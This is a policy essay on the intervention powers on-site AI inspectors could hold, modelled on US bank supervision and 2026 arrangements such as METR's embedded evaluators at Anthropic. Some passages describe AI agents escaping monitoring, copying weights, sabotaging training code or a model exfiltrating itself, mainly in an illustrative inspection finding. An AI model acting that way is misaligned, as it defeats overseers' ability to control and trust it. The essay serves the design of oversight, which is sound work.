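# What On-Site AI Inspectors Could Do About a Problem: Powers from Written Findings to Halting Training

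## On-site AI inspectors and the parts of a power to intervene

An on-site AI inspector would be a government official who works continuously at one frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), with access to its staff, records and systems. The idea comes from older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors in offices at power plants. Bank regulators keep standing teams on the largest banks. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Several writers on AI policy want similar oversight of companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

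An inspector who finds a problem needs authority as well as access to do something about it. Access is the right to look, which in practice means reading internal documents and logs, sitting in on meetings and questioning engineers. Authority is the right to change what the company does next. It is possible to have a great deal of one and none of the other. Someone with a badge and a login to every system may have no power over the company's plans, while an agency that can legally ban a product may have no idea what is happening inside the company. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Peter Wills argues that a regulator needs both, and he calls the combination supervision.

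### What a power can attach to

Developers make a model in a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months and occupies thousands of specialised chips. The run adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Because hardware fails, engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If the run crashes or someone orders a halt, they can resume from the latest checkpoint. A halt delays the company and leaves its chips idle, but the company keeps the work it has saved. A checkpoint is also a usable model, so if an order stopped the run but did not cover the checkpoint, the company could still use what it had made so far.

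Companies often use a new model in-house before they sell it, or without ever selling it. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders may not know it is happening. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, gives a recent example: a week after introducing GPT-6 Astra to the public, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

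A company can switch off a publicly released model if customers reach it through the company's own servers. Once the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, so a power to undo the release is of little use.

A government could attach a power to any of these stages, and the choice matters because a regulator with authority only over public release could do nothing about a model that a company was using internally to help build the next one. Leicht thinks the time for government to intervene may come long before deployment, for instance when staff decide how to set up a training run.

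### The seven parts of a power

"The power to halt training" is a label, and it leaves out most of what a company, a court or an inspector would want to know. Seven things settle how any such power works:

- The trigger is the fact that permits an official to act, or in some laws requires it. A serious incident could be a trigger, and so could a missed deadline.
- The evidence required is how sure the official must be that the trigger has occurred. A reasonable suspicion is quick to reach. Proof takes longer, and a training run may be over by then.
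- Somebody decides. It may be the inspector in the building, the head of the agency, a minister or a judge.
- The order takes effect at some moment. A summary order binds before the company has had a hearing, and other orders bind only afterwards.
- It lasts for a fixed number of days, or until someone lifts it.
- It ends in some way: it expires, the company fixes the problem, or the agency changes its mind. The law may put the burden on the company to show that the danger has passed, or on the agency to show that it has not.
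- Somebody reviews it, perhaps a more senior official or a court. A lot depends on whether the order stays in force during the appeal. A company can also give up its right to contest an order and agree to it, which makes it a consent order.

Two powers with the same name, such as a power to halt training, can differ in all seven parts. One law might let an inspector halt a run at two in the morning on reasonable suspicion, with the halt lapsing after 48 hours unless the agency's head confirms it. Another might let only the agency's head halt a run, after a hearing and on proof of serious danger, for as long as the danger lasts. An inspector who discovers that a model is copying itself out of the company's network could use the first power but would find the second nearly useless. The second is better suited to a company with chronically weak security, because the problem will take more than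 two days to fix and there is time for a hearing.

The trigger also depends on how legislators write the underlying duties. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, distinguish specific rules, such as a requirement to run a particular test in a particular way, from high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. They recommend starting with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They argue that regulators currently know too little to write good rules and are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. That is plausible, but principles make it harder for inspectors to act. Anyone can check whether a company ran a test, but whether a system is "safe and secure" is a judgement that the company's own experts can dispute, so an official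 has reason to hesitate before basing a drastic order on it.

Regulators usually hold several powers and arrange them from mild to severe, so that each is available if the one below it fails. This is a ladder of powers, an idea that owes much to the theory of responsive regulation. For a frontier developer it would look roughly like this:

| Rung | What the official or agency does | What the company may still do |
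|---|---|---|
| Finding | An inspector states in writing that a practice is deficient and sets a date for correcting it | Carry on while it makes the correction |
| Referral | The inspector passes the finding to agency leadership, which can issue binding orders | Carry on until the leadership acts |
| Delay of release | The agency forbids public release until a set date or until the company meets a condition | Train the model and use it internally |
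| Restriction | The agency caps an activity, such as the computing power that AI agents may use unsupervised | Continue below the cap |
| Stop order | The agency orders the company to cease an activity, such as a release or a training run | Whatever the order does not cover |

The order of the rungs is only approximate. A company days from a major launch might well prefer a cap on its internal experiments to a three-month delay.

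### How the main proposals divide seeing from acting

Wills goes furthest in giving the regulator authority of its own. Under his scheme, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a threshold amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start by giving informal guidance and spreading good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. In his longer academic article, Wills adds powers to prohibit a deployment outright and to undo one that has already happened.

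Most of these powers concern deployment, but the licence extends them to training. If a company may run large training runs only under supervision, then taking away its permission should stop them as well. Halting a run is therefore the most severe measure in the scheme, with few steps between it and an order about deployment. In the essay, Wills names serious risk as the trigger but sets no standard of evidence, time limit or route of appeal. He acknowledges that supervisors might use so much discretion arbitrarily or too eagerly, that companies might not know how to comply, and that officials who deal daily with better-paid experts might come to defer to them. He thinks careful design and good hiring can make these problems manageable. Much of that design would consist of setting the missing evidence standard, time limit and appeal route.

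Dedicated continuous supervision, a closely related scheme, adopts Wills's powers and focuses on how supervisors should monitor a company. "Continuous" means that the regulator receives information all the time, through frequent reports, automated feeds, regular meetings and unannounced questions, and not only when a new product is due. "Dedicated" means that a team stays with one company long enough to learn its systems and its people. On this view, whether the team is based in the company's building is a practical detail, and British bank supervisors mostly are not. The case for continuity is that the gravest risks may arise from internal deployment, between product launches, when nobody would have scheduled an examination. The case for authority is that supervisors who cannot threaten consequences have little bargaining power and may be unable to prevent a disaster they can see happening.

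Leicht would separate inspection from the power to intervene. He wants private evaluators to be based permanently inside AI companies, where they would read logs, follow internal chat and ask to speak to executives, with a direct line to government. He prefers private organisations because the US government lacks the expertise, departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, company safety teams already trust the evaluators, and placing officials in the daily life of private firms is more intrusive than he would like. The evaluators would have almost no authority beyond carrying out what the government asks of them. The "red button" Leicht lists among their functions is the phone number of someone in government who can intervene. If the evaluators see something alarming, they can call that person, who must then decide separately whether to act.

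In this arrangement, the White House decides and relies mostly on the companies' reluctance to defy it. Leicht admits that the arrangement is "not precisely constitutional" and would prefer legislation. He defends it as the only option likely to exist in time, since he expects companies that are planning stock market listings, or that value their relations with the administration, to comply without suing. He may be right, but an informal request has no standard of evidence and no set end, and a company that complies quietly leaves courts nothing to review. The scheme also depends on the person who answers the telephone wanting to act.

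The plan in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is meant instead to let the United States and China check that both are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Each country's inspectors would enter the other's AI companies, an arrangement called "whole-lab inspection". They would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to communications, work logs, code and records of how the chips are being used. The article compares their view to that of a company's chief information security officer. They would not have an operator's powers, so they could see a forbidden training run but could not end it themselves.

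The article is not quite consistent on this point, because it also describes inspectors exercising authority by limiting how long AI agents may work on their own and disallowing the deployment of a model. The more coherent reading is that governments set the limits and enforce them at home, while inspectors report breaches. If a government declined to act against its own company, the other side could only apply the kinds of pressure that states use against each other, and the article mentions export controls and sabotage of the chip supply chain. Such pressure differs greatly from an order that a named official can issue on a known trigger and a court can later examine. Contracts are another possible source of authority, and Rosenbacke and colleagues have proposed a stop authority based on them.

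### What outsiders can do in December 2026

The outsiders who now do this kind of work inside an American frontier developer are private evaluators, there by invitation. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a warning about human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) set out the terms: desks, access badges, a view of training and safety procedures, and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Evaluators could also publish what access the company had refused them.

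Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the access had begun for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The fullest account of the terms is a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, though it can require METR to remove some kinds of sensitive information. OpenAI's chief executive had praised the idea, but the company had announced no plan of its own by then.

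These terms give METR generous access but no authority to delay a release, restrict internal use or halt a training run. Its leverage is publication, which may be considerable for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But a critical report does not oblige Anthropic to act by any date, and in that respect it is weaker than a finding. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but the comparison holds only for access, because a bank examiner can refer a problem to an agency that issues binding orders. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a second group of evaluators, from the consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also wrote that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

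The other arrangement is an accord that President Trump and technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a narrower test than whether the systems are safe, and it judges them against the company's own intentions.

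The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

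Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing it, although the text leaves room for turning the promises into law later. The published commitments give auditors no power to stop anything, and because they are voluntary, they give the task force no order to enforce. If an auditor concluded in February that a company's controls had failed during a training run, they could report it to the board committee, and the company would decide whether to stop.

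## Written findings and referral to agency leadership

When a bank examiner in the United States finds a problem, the examiner describes it in writing and the bank must respond. Examiners cannot issue orders themselves, so if the response is poor, they refer the matter to officials who can. Banks usually comply well before that. This is the closest working model for the two weakest powers an AI inspector could have, which are writing a finding and making a referral. It is also easier to study than it used to be. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) noted that one of the bank regulators published its internal manual on findings for the first time in August 2026.

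That regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and some state banks. All three use a written finding called a matter requiring attention, or MRA.

### A matter requiring attention, from draft to closure

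The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) allows an examiner to issue an MRA on two grounds. The first is a bank practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or poses a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits. The second is a substantive violation of banking law, such as one that forms a pattern or involves self-dealing by insiders.

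Each MRA covers a single concern and has five parts, which the OCC calls the Five Cs:

- The concern is the practice itself, with an explanation of how it meets the standard. If the bank broke a law, the examiner cites it and gives the dates and amounts.
- The cause is whatever lies behind the problem, including, where possible, the names of the people responsible. If nobody knows the cause, the bank must find out.
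- The consequence is what could happen to the bank if nothing changes.
- The corrective action is what the board and management must achieve. Examiners may not dictate in detail how to do it. They also may not write "we recommend" or "the board should", because such phrases make the work sound optional.
- The commitment is management's promise to do the work, with dates and the names of those who will do it.

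The examiner-in-charge, who leads the work at that bank, sends the MRA to the board and management in a formal letter or report. Under the manual, only unusually heavy demands need higher approval. A deputy comptroller must approve requiring the bank to search its old records for further cases, and a more senior official must approve requiring it to hire an outside consultant for the search. Examiners should also consult the agency's lawyers before mentioning possible enforcement in a letter.

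If managers cannot say during the examination how they will fix the problem, they have 30 days after receiving the letter to explain how. The OCC expects the board to hold them accountable for doing this. Examiners normally check progress every quarter, and a bank that needs more time must ask in writing before the deadline.

To close an MRA, examiners must confirm that the bank has made the correction and that it works. They rely heavily on the bank's internal auditors if the auditors have tested the correction and the OCC rates their work satisfactory. Examiners must then close the finding without waiting to see whether the improvement lasts. If the same problem returns within three years, they can issue a repeat MRA.

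The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent form, the matter requiring immediate attention, or MRIA. *Standard Terminology for Communication of Examination/Inspection Findings* reserved it for matters of the highest priority, including earlier criticisms that had grown more serious because the bank neglected them. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) instructed Federal Reserve staff to write both kinds of finding plainly enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is deficient and what would count as fixed. Explaining what would count as fixed would be just as useful in a finding about an AI company, because an instruction like "improve your monitoring" could mean many different things.

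### How a finding reaches someone who can issue an order

When a bank misses its deadline, the examiner marks the MRA as past due and the OCC can escalate. According to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the next step is often a memorandum of understanding, which the agency drafts and both sides sign. It looks like an order but is not public and does not bind the bank. If the board fails to honour it, the OCC may treat that as strong evidence that a formal order is needed. The agency can skip steps when circumstances warrant.

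An examiner can recommend enforcement but must consult the enforcement lawyers, who check that the facts and the law support the action, and a more senior official makes the decision. The OCC aims to present a proposed action to the bank within 180 days of starting the examination that led to it. That may be fast enough to address weak lending controls, but a developer could start and finish a training run in that time.

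An MRA requires only that harm could reasonably be expected, but to issue a formal order over a bad practice, the OCC must show an "unsafe or unsound practice", which since 2 November 2026 has meant that material harm is likely or has already happened. In their final rule, the OCC and FDIC also state that failing to fix an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice (Federal Register, 2026). A bank could therefore ignore a valid finding and the memorandum that followed, and the agency would still have to prove that material harm was likely or had already happened before it could compel the bank to act.

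A separate OCC procedure avoids this problem. If a large bank has serious weaknesses in its internal controls or information security, the OCC can send it a notice of deficiency under the agency's written safety standards, even when the weaknesses would not justify an MRA. The bank generally has 30 days to submit a plan. If it doesn't submit an acceptable plan, or fails to carry out any material part of it, the OCC must order it to correct the deficiency. The order depends on the bank's failure to submit or follow a plan, which is much easier to prove than a likely disaster. Legislators writing powers for AI inspectors would do better to copy this procedure than the MRA.

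### Why banks act on findings that are not orders

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on the six components that give the CAMELS system its name: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give each bank an overall rating. Regulators consider these ratings when a bank asks to merge or expand, so a poor rating can delay a chief executive's plans for years.

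Some consequences are written into law. To count as "well managed", a national bank generally needs a rating of 1 or 2 both overall and for management. If a bank with a financial subsidiary loses that status, it must sign an agreement with the OCC within 45 days of being notified, and the agreement may restrict its activities. If the bank does not correct the problem within 180 days, the OCC may make it give up control of the subsidiary. Unresolved findings are evidence of poor management, so a bank has reason to resolve them even if it expects no order.

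It also knows that an order may follow. The American Action Forum, which supports limiting examiners' discretion, argues that informal findings are often mandates in practice. That is fair, and it is why the system works with so few formal orders.

A frontier developer has no comparable reason to care about a rating, because it does not need a regulator's safety approval to build another data centre or buy a smaller company. Under Wills's proposed licensing scheme, a rating could help determine how large a training run a company may undertake. Without such a consequence, a company would have little reason to act on an inspector's findings unless it believed that the agency would escalate.

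### The secrecy of findings

Banks must keep MRAs, ratings and memoranda of understanding confidential. The OCC forbids banks to reveal informal enforcement actions or proposed orders except as OCC disclosure rules allow. A bank must follow those rules even when it has a separate legal duty to disclose something, for instance to its shareholders.

Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that bankers talk more freely to examiners if their admissions will not appear in the newspapers. They also argue that because depositors can withdraw their money within hours, news of a fixable problem could start a run that destroys the bank.

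But secrecy also protects the regulator, because shareholders, journalists and legislators cannot ask why a finding has been open for two years if they do not know it exists. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had unresolved findings that its depositors had never heard of. One supporter of narrower findings complained to the agencies that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private dealings with individual banks, where outsiders could not see what regulators were demanding.

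The argument about runs does not apply to AI companies, because a developer's models would not become more dangerous if customers left after a bad finding. The argument about candour does apply, and publishing a description of a gap in monitoring would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish promptly that a finding exists, its general subject and its deadline, and hold back the technical details until the company has fixed the problem.

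### The narrowing of bank findings in 2025 and 2026

The OCC and FDIC proposed their new standard for findings in October 2025 and issued the final rule on 27 August 2026. Under the rule, harm to a bank's "financial condition" means only losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Jones Day pointed out that this list covers every CAMELS component except management. Examiners will now find it harder to formally criticise a bank with chaotic procedures but healthy accounts, although they can still act on substantive violations of law and on technology failures severe enough to threaten the bank's finances.

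For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation". They must state that it requires no corrective action, and they are not allowed to track the bank's response or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it.

The OCC began reviewing older findings before the final rule was issued. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported a 27 February letter in which the head of the agency told bank chief executives that it was reviewing outstanding MRAs against the test of material financial risk. In May, US bank regulators also proposed tying the CAMELS ratings more closely to financial condition, a proposal the OCC and FDIC described as still pending when they issued the final rule.

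The Federal Reserve made its own changes through guidance to staff, released in November 2025 and updated in April 2026. Guynn and Williams allow an MRA or MRIA on safety grounds only for a deficiency that has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action over an unsafe practice needs an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. If a bank finds a problem itself and promptly takes reasonable steps to correct it, staff will normally treat the problem as an observation.

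Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a press release (Federal Reserve, 2025) that this sharpens the focus of supervision rather than narrowing it. Supporters of the OCC and FDIC rule told the agencies that too many findings concerned matters other than financial risk and that bank employees were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. They have a point about the number of findings. According to Banking Exchange, a large bank could have 100 or more open at once, and at the time its board had to review and approve management's response to each one. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs under the rule, saving banks more than $100 million a year.

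Critics replied that a regulator who waits until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Some argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience as supervisors and that MRAs remain available before harm becomes likely. They argued that examiners in 2022 could have foreseen a steep rise in interest rates and issued an MRA to a bank vulnerable to such a rise. The agencies accepted that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, but thought this unlikely.

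Whoever is right about banks, the Federal Reserve's test would suit frontier AI poorly because it requires both the probability and the harm to be significant. Suppose one practice has a 50% chance of causing a $10 million loss and another has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million in each case, but the second practice might not meet the test because the loss is so unlikely. Many of the dangers that worry people about AI are also unlikely but severe. The early evidence for them tends to be procedural, such as a missing log or a skipped review, and bank examiners now have to handle many problems of that kind with observations that a bank may ignore.

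### METR's findings on Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, has produced the closest equivalent to an examiner's finding about a frontier developer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, and METR reviewed parts of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

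Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

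A bank examiner who had reached those conclusions about a bank's controls would want to see the controls at work. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's embedded access began, so they could not check its claims against the company's logs or test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

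METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

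METR could publish that disagreement, but it could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because its staff are socially too close to the people they assess. That goes too far, since the October review told the public something unflattering that it could not have learned otherwise. Oddly, a bank must act on an MRA even though it is secret, while Anthropic may do as it likes about METR's public reviews.

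### A worked example: unmonitored agents

Developers increasingly give AI agents work inside the company, such as writing code and running experiments. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors this use. Software reviews agents' activity afterwards, and controls can block some actions as they happen. The system has had gaps, and the incidents Mowshowitz covers in *Anthropic Risk Report* include one in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

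Suppose that an inspector finds a similar gap at a fictional developer whose published safety policy promises to monitor all internal agents. The inspector compares the record of every agent session that the company's computers ran in September with the record of sessions that reached the monitoring software. With the security team's permission, the inspector also stages 40 sessions in which an agent appears to break the rules. A finding in the OCC's format might look like this, with invented figures:

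| Part | What the inspector writes |
|---|---|
| Concern | Of 40,000 agent sessions in September, 2,000 never reached the monitor. In 150 of those, the agent could copy model weights or change training code. The monitor flagged 24 of the 40 staged sessions. |
| Cause | Engineers can start agents through a research tool that nobody connected to the monitor. The head of infrastructure is responsible for the tool. |
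| Consequence | An agent could steal weights or sabotage training code, and the company might not find out for weeks. |
| Corrective action | Within 48 hours, remove access to weights and training code from every unmonitored agent. Within 30 days, bring all agent sessions under monitoring. Within 60 days, pass the detection test below. |
| Commitment | The chief information security officer signs for each date. The board receives a copy. |
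| Test for closing | For 14 days in a row, the inspector's comparison of the two records shows no missing session. The monitor then flags at least 45 of 50 new staged sessions, and a person reviews each flag within four hours. |

The finding leaves the method to the company, which could connect the research tool to the monitor or shut the tool down. It also uses the company's own promise as the standard. An AI inspector would have few "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" to cite, and executives have a harder time disputing a standard they wrote themselves.

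The detection test is strict but passable. A monitor that catches 80% of such sessions has about a 5% chance of flagging 45 or more out of 50, while one that catches 95% has about a 96% chance. The inspector has to design the new sessions and keep them from the monitoring team, which could otherwise tune the software to the test.

Two features depart from current bank practice. First, the inspector runs the tests personally instead of relying on the company's auditors, because the reliability of the company's own checks is in doubt. Second, the 14-day requirement is a short version of the wait that the OCC now forbids. The requirement is useful here because engineers keep inventing new ways to start agents, so a single day of complete records would prove little.

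The company might object that no agent has done anything wrong. That objection could be a serious obstacle under a rule like the OCC's, which bars findings based on speculative harm. A statute for AI inspectors could remove the obstacle by allowing a finding whenever a developer has failed to maintain a safeguard it promised.

If unmonitored agents can still reach the weights after the 48 hours, the inspector should refer the matter to agency leadership that day, without waiting for the later deadlines. The referral would contain both sets of records, the results of the staged sessions, the company's reply and a draft order limited to removing the agents' access. The agency's lawyers could check the file in hours, because they would only need to establish that the company accepted a deadline and missed it.

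## Consent orders, asset caps and automatic restrictions on banks

The leaders of a US bank regulator can respond to an examiner's referral with the formal powers in 12 U.S.C. 1818. Orders under this statute bind the bank, courts can enforce them, and the agency must normally publish them.

### The four formal powers

| Power | What the agency must show | When it binds | How to fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
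| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice or a breach of law, whether past, present or about to happen | 30 days after the agency serves its final order, following a hearing | Appeal to a federal appeals court |
| Temporary order | Conduct likely to make the bank insolvent, drain or weaken it, or harm depositors before the hearing ends | At once, on service | Ask a federal district court within ten days to lift or limit it |
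| Removal of a person | Misconduct, resulting harm or personal gain, and dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety | After a hearing, though the agency can suspend the person first | Appeal; a suspended person has ten days to ask a district court for a stay |
| Money penalty | A violation; larger sums require recklessness or knowledge | When the agency's assessment becomes final | Request a hearing, then appeal |

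A cease-and-desist order can require a bank not only to stop a practice but also to repay customers, hire qualified managers, sell assets or restrict its growth. The agency can open a case before a breach occurs if it has reasonable cause to believe that one is coming. But it must hold a hearing if the bank wants one, and a contested case can last for years.

In an emergency, the agency can serve a temporary order along with the notice of charges that opens the ordinary case. The order lasts until that case ends unless a court lifts it. The agency can also use a temporary order when a bank's books are so incomplete that examiners cannot work out its financial condition. This second ground would suit AI inspectors well, because an inspector who finds that a company kept no logs of what its agents did last week can show that in an afternoon, while proving that a model is likely to cause a disaster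 could take months.

Regulators can also act against individuals, including quite junior staff. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), for example, settled a case against a former team manager at TD Bank. The final penalties can be much smaller than those the regulator sought. The OCC sought $18.5 million from three former Wells Fargo executives and settled for $150,000 in total, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

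### Why banks sign

Most banks agree to the order without a hearing, and it can then take effect on the day they sign. TD Bank said in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), which dealt with the bank's failure to stop money laundering, that it wanted to cooperate and to avoid the cost of administrative and court proceedings. Banks also have reason to avoid a contested hearing because it would make the examiners' evidence public, and because the agency bringing the case also rules on their mergers and new branches.

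TD neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings. The OCC promised not to bring another cease-and-desist case over the conduct it already knew about, but it kept the right to fine the bank and take action against its staff. In return, TD gave up the notice of charges, the hearing, court review and any later challenge to the order's validity. The order puts the agency in a much stronger position, because it can now penalise the bank just for missing a deadline in the order, without proving that the original practice was unsafe.

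Banks have less bargaining power over consent orders than the name suggests. Levitt recounts in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that some of the bank's top executives flew to Washington to argue against the Federal Reserve's order while officials were preparing it, without success. The directors signed it anyway. Because banks sign these orders, judges seldom decide how long or how strict a restriction on growth may be.

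Most of the TD order sets deadlines for work the bank had to do. Within 15 days the board had to appoint a compliance committee with a majority of outside directors. Within 60 days the bank had to propose independent consultants to assess its controls and to search past transactions for suspicious activity it should have reported. Within 120 days it had to give the OCC a plan with dates and the names of the people responsible for the work, followed by quarterly progress reports.

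An order like this also gives the examiner more authority. TD needed the written agreement of the examiner-in-charge to adopt its plan, hire the consultants, open a branch or enter a new market. The examiner could also make the bank add related MRAs to the plan, so that findings it might have ignored became binding under the order. An AI agency could divide the work the same way, with its leaders issuing one order after careful deliberation and the on-site inspector approving or refusing individual steps under it.

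But a frontier developer that needed no licence to expand might prefer to risk losing at the hearing and keep training in the meantime.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

Wells Fargo staff under pressure to meet sales quotas opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Investigators found roughly 1.5 million such accounts from 2011 to 2015, and in September 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*. The bank also agreed to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2016) over its sales practices. More scandals surfaced, and the Federal Reserve concluded that the problems extended beyond one sales programme.

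On 2 February 2018, Janet Yellen's last day as chair, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had sufficiently improved its controls. The *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) faulted the bank for pursuing growth without building adequate controls and not fully correcting deficiencies that supervisors had already identified. The Federal Reserve's announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), explained that the bank could continue taking deposits and making loans. The bank agreed to replace four directors, and every current director had to sign the order.

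Under the limit, the average of the bank's total assets at the end of each quarter and the one before could not exceed its total on 31 December 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Both figures came from a report that the bank already had to file, so no new measurement was needed. The first test was on 30 June 2018, almost five months after the order.

To be free of the cap, Wells Fargo had to do the following:

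1. Submit plans within 60 days for stronger oversight by the board and better management of risk.
2. Get the Federal Reserve's written acceptance of those plans.
3. Adopt and implement them, and have an outside expert review the result to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. The order set a date of 30 September 2018 for this review.
4. Receive written notice that it had met all the conditions.

Ending the rest of the order required a second outside review, to check whether the improvements worked and would last, but lifting the cap did not.

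Executives first expected to finish by the end of 2018, but the work took more than six years longer. Levitt describes a branch manager who looked into a complaint and found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a closet. They were there because the bank had no adequate system for making sure that staff processed them. Wells Fargo hired thousands of people to check thousands of other processes for similar gaps. Panels scored the executives responsible for each repair from 1 to 100 and made those with low scores redo the work. The bank and the Federal Reserve also spent months settling what "adopt and implement" meant.

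Wells Fargo expected the cap to cost it $300 million to $400 million in profit in 2018, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. By February 2025, Levitt put the total at about $36 billion, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its main competitors and kept its usual profit margins. That estimate is probably too high, because a bank with that reputation might have lost customers anyway and the cap did not always limit its growth. More than five years after the cap began, the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said it was "not a material limitation" for the time being because loan demand was weak, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO says Fed asset cap will cause pain eventually*.

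The cap hurt people outside the bank most in April 2020, when the government asked banks to pass on emergency loans to small businesses. Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion before reaching the cap. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap for these loans, but when the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, the bank had arranged only about $120 million. Any cap needs a quick way to make exceptions, preferably one the agency has worked out before the emergency.

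The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 and left the other provisions in place. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended those provisions on 5 March 2026, after the second outside review. By then the bank had grown to $2.08 trillion in assets.

### TD Bank and the threat of forced shrinkage

In January 2023, the OCC warned that it would consider restricting the growth of banks that did not fix known problems on time (American Banker, *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*). In October 2024, it imposed such a restriction on TD's two US banks, which had processed hundreds of millions of dollars in highly suspicious transactions since at least 2020. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a $450 million penalty and a cap that limited the two banks' combined assets to their level on 30 September 2024, which was about $434 billion (Muccigrosso, 2025, *What's next for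 Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*).

The OCC also addressed a weakness in the Federal Reserve's Wells Fargo order, which froze the bank's size but did not automatically become stricter if the bank was slow to comply. If TD misses the deadline in its approved plan, the OCC may make it shrink by up to 7%, and by up to 7% more for each further year it fails to comply. TD's banks started with $434 billion in assets, so the first cut could take them down to about $404 billion and the second to about $375 billion. TD would have 30 days to submit a plan for each reduction and 60 days after approval to carry it out.

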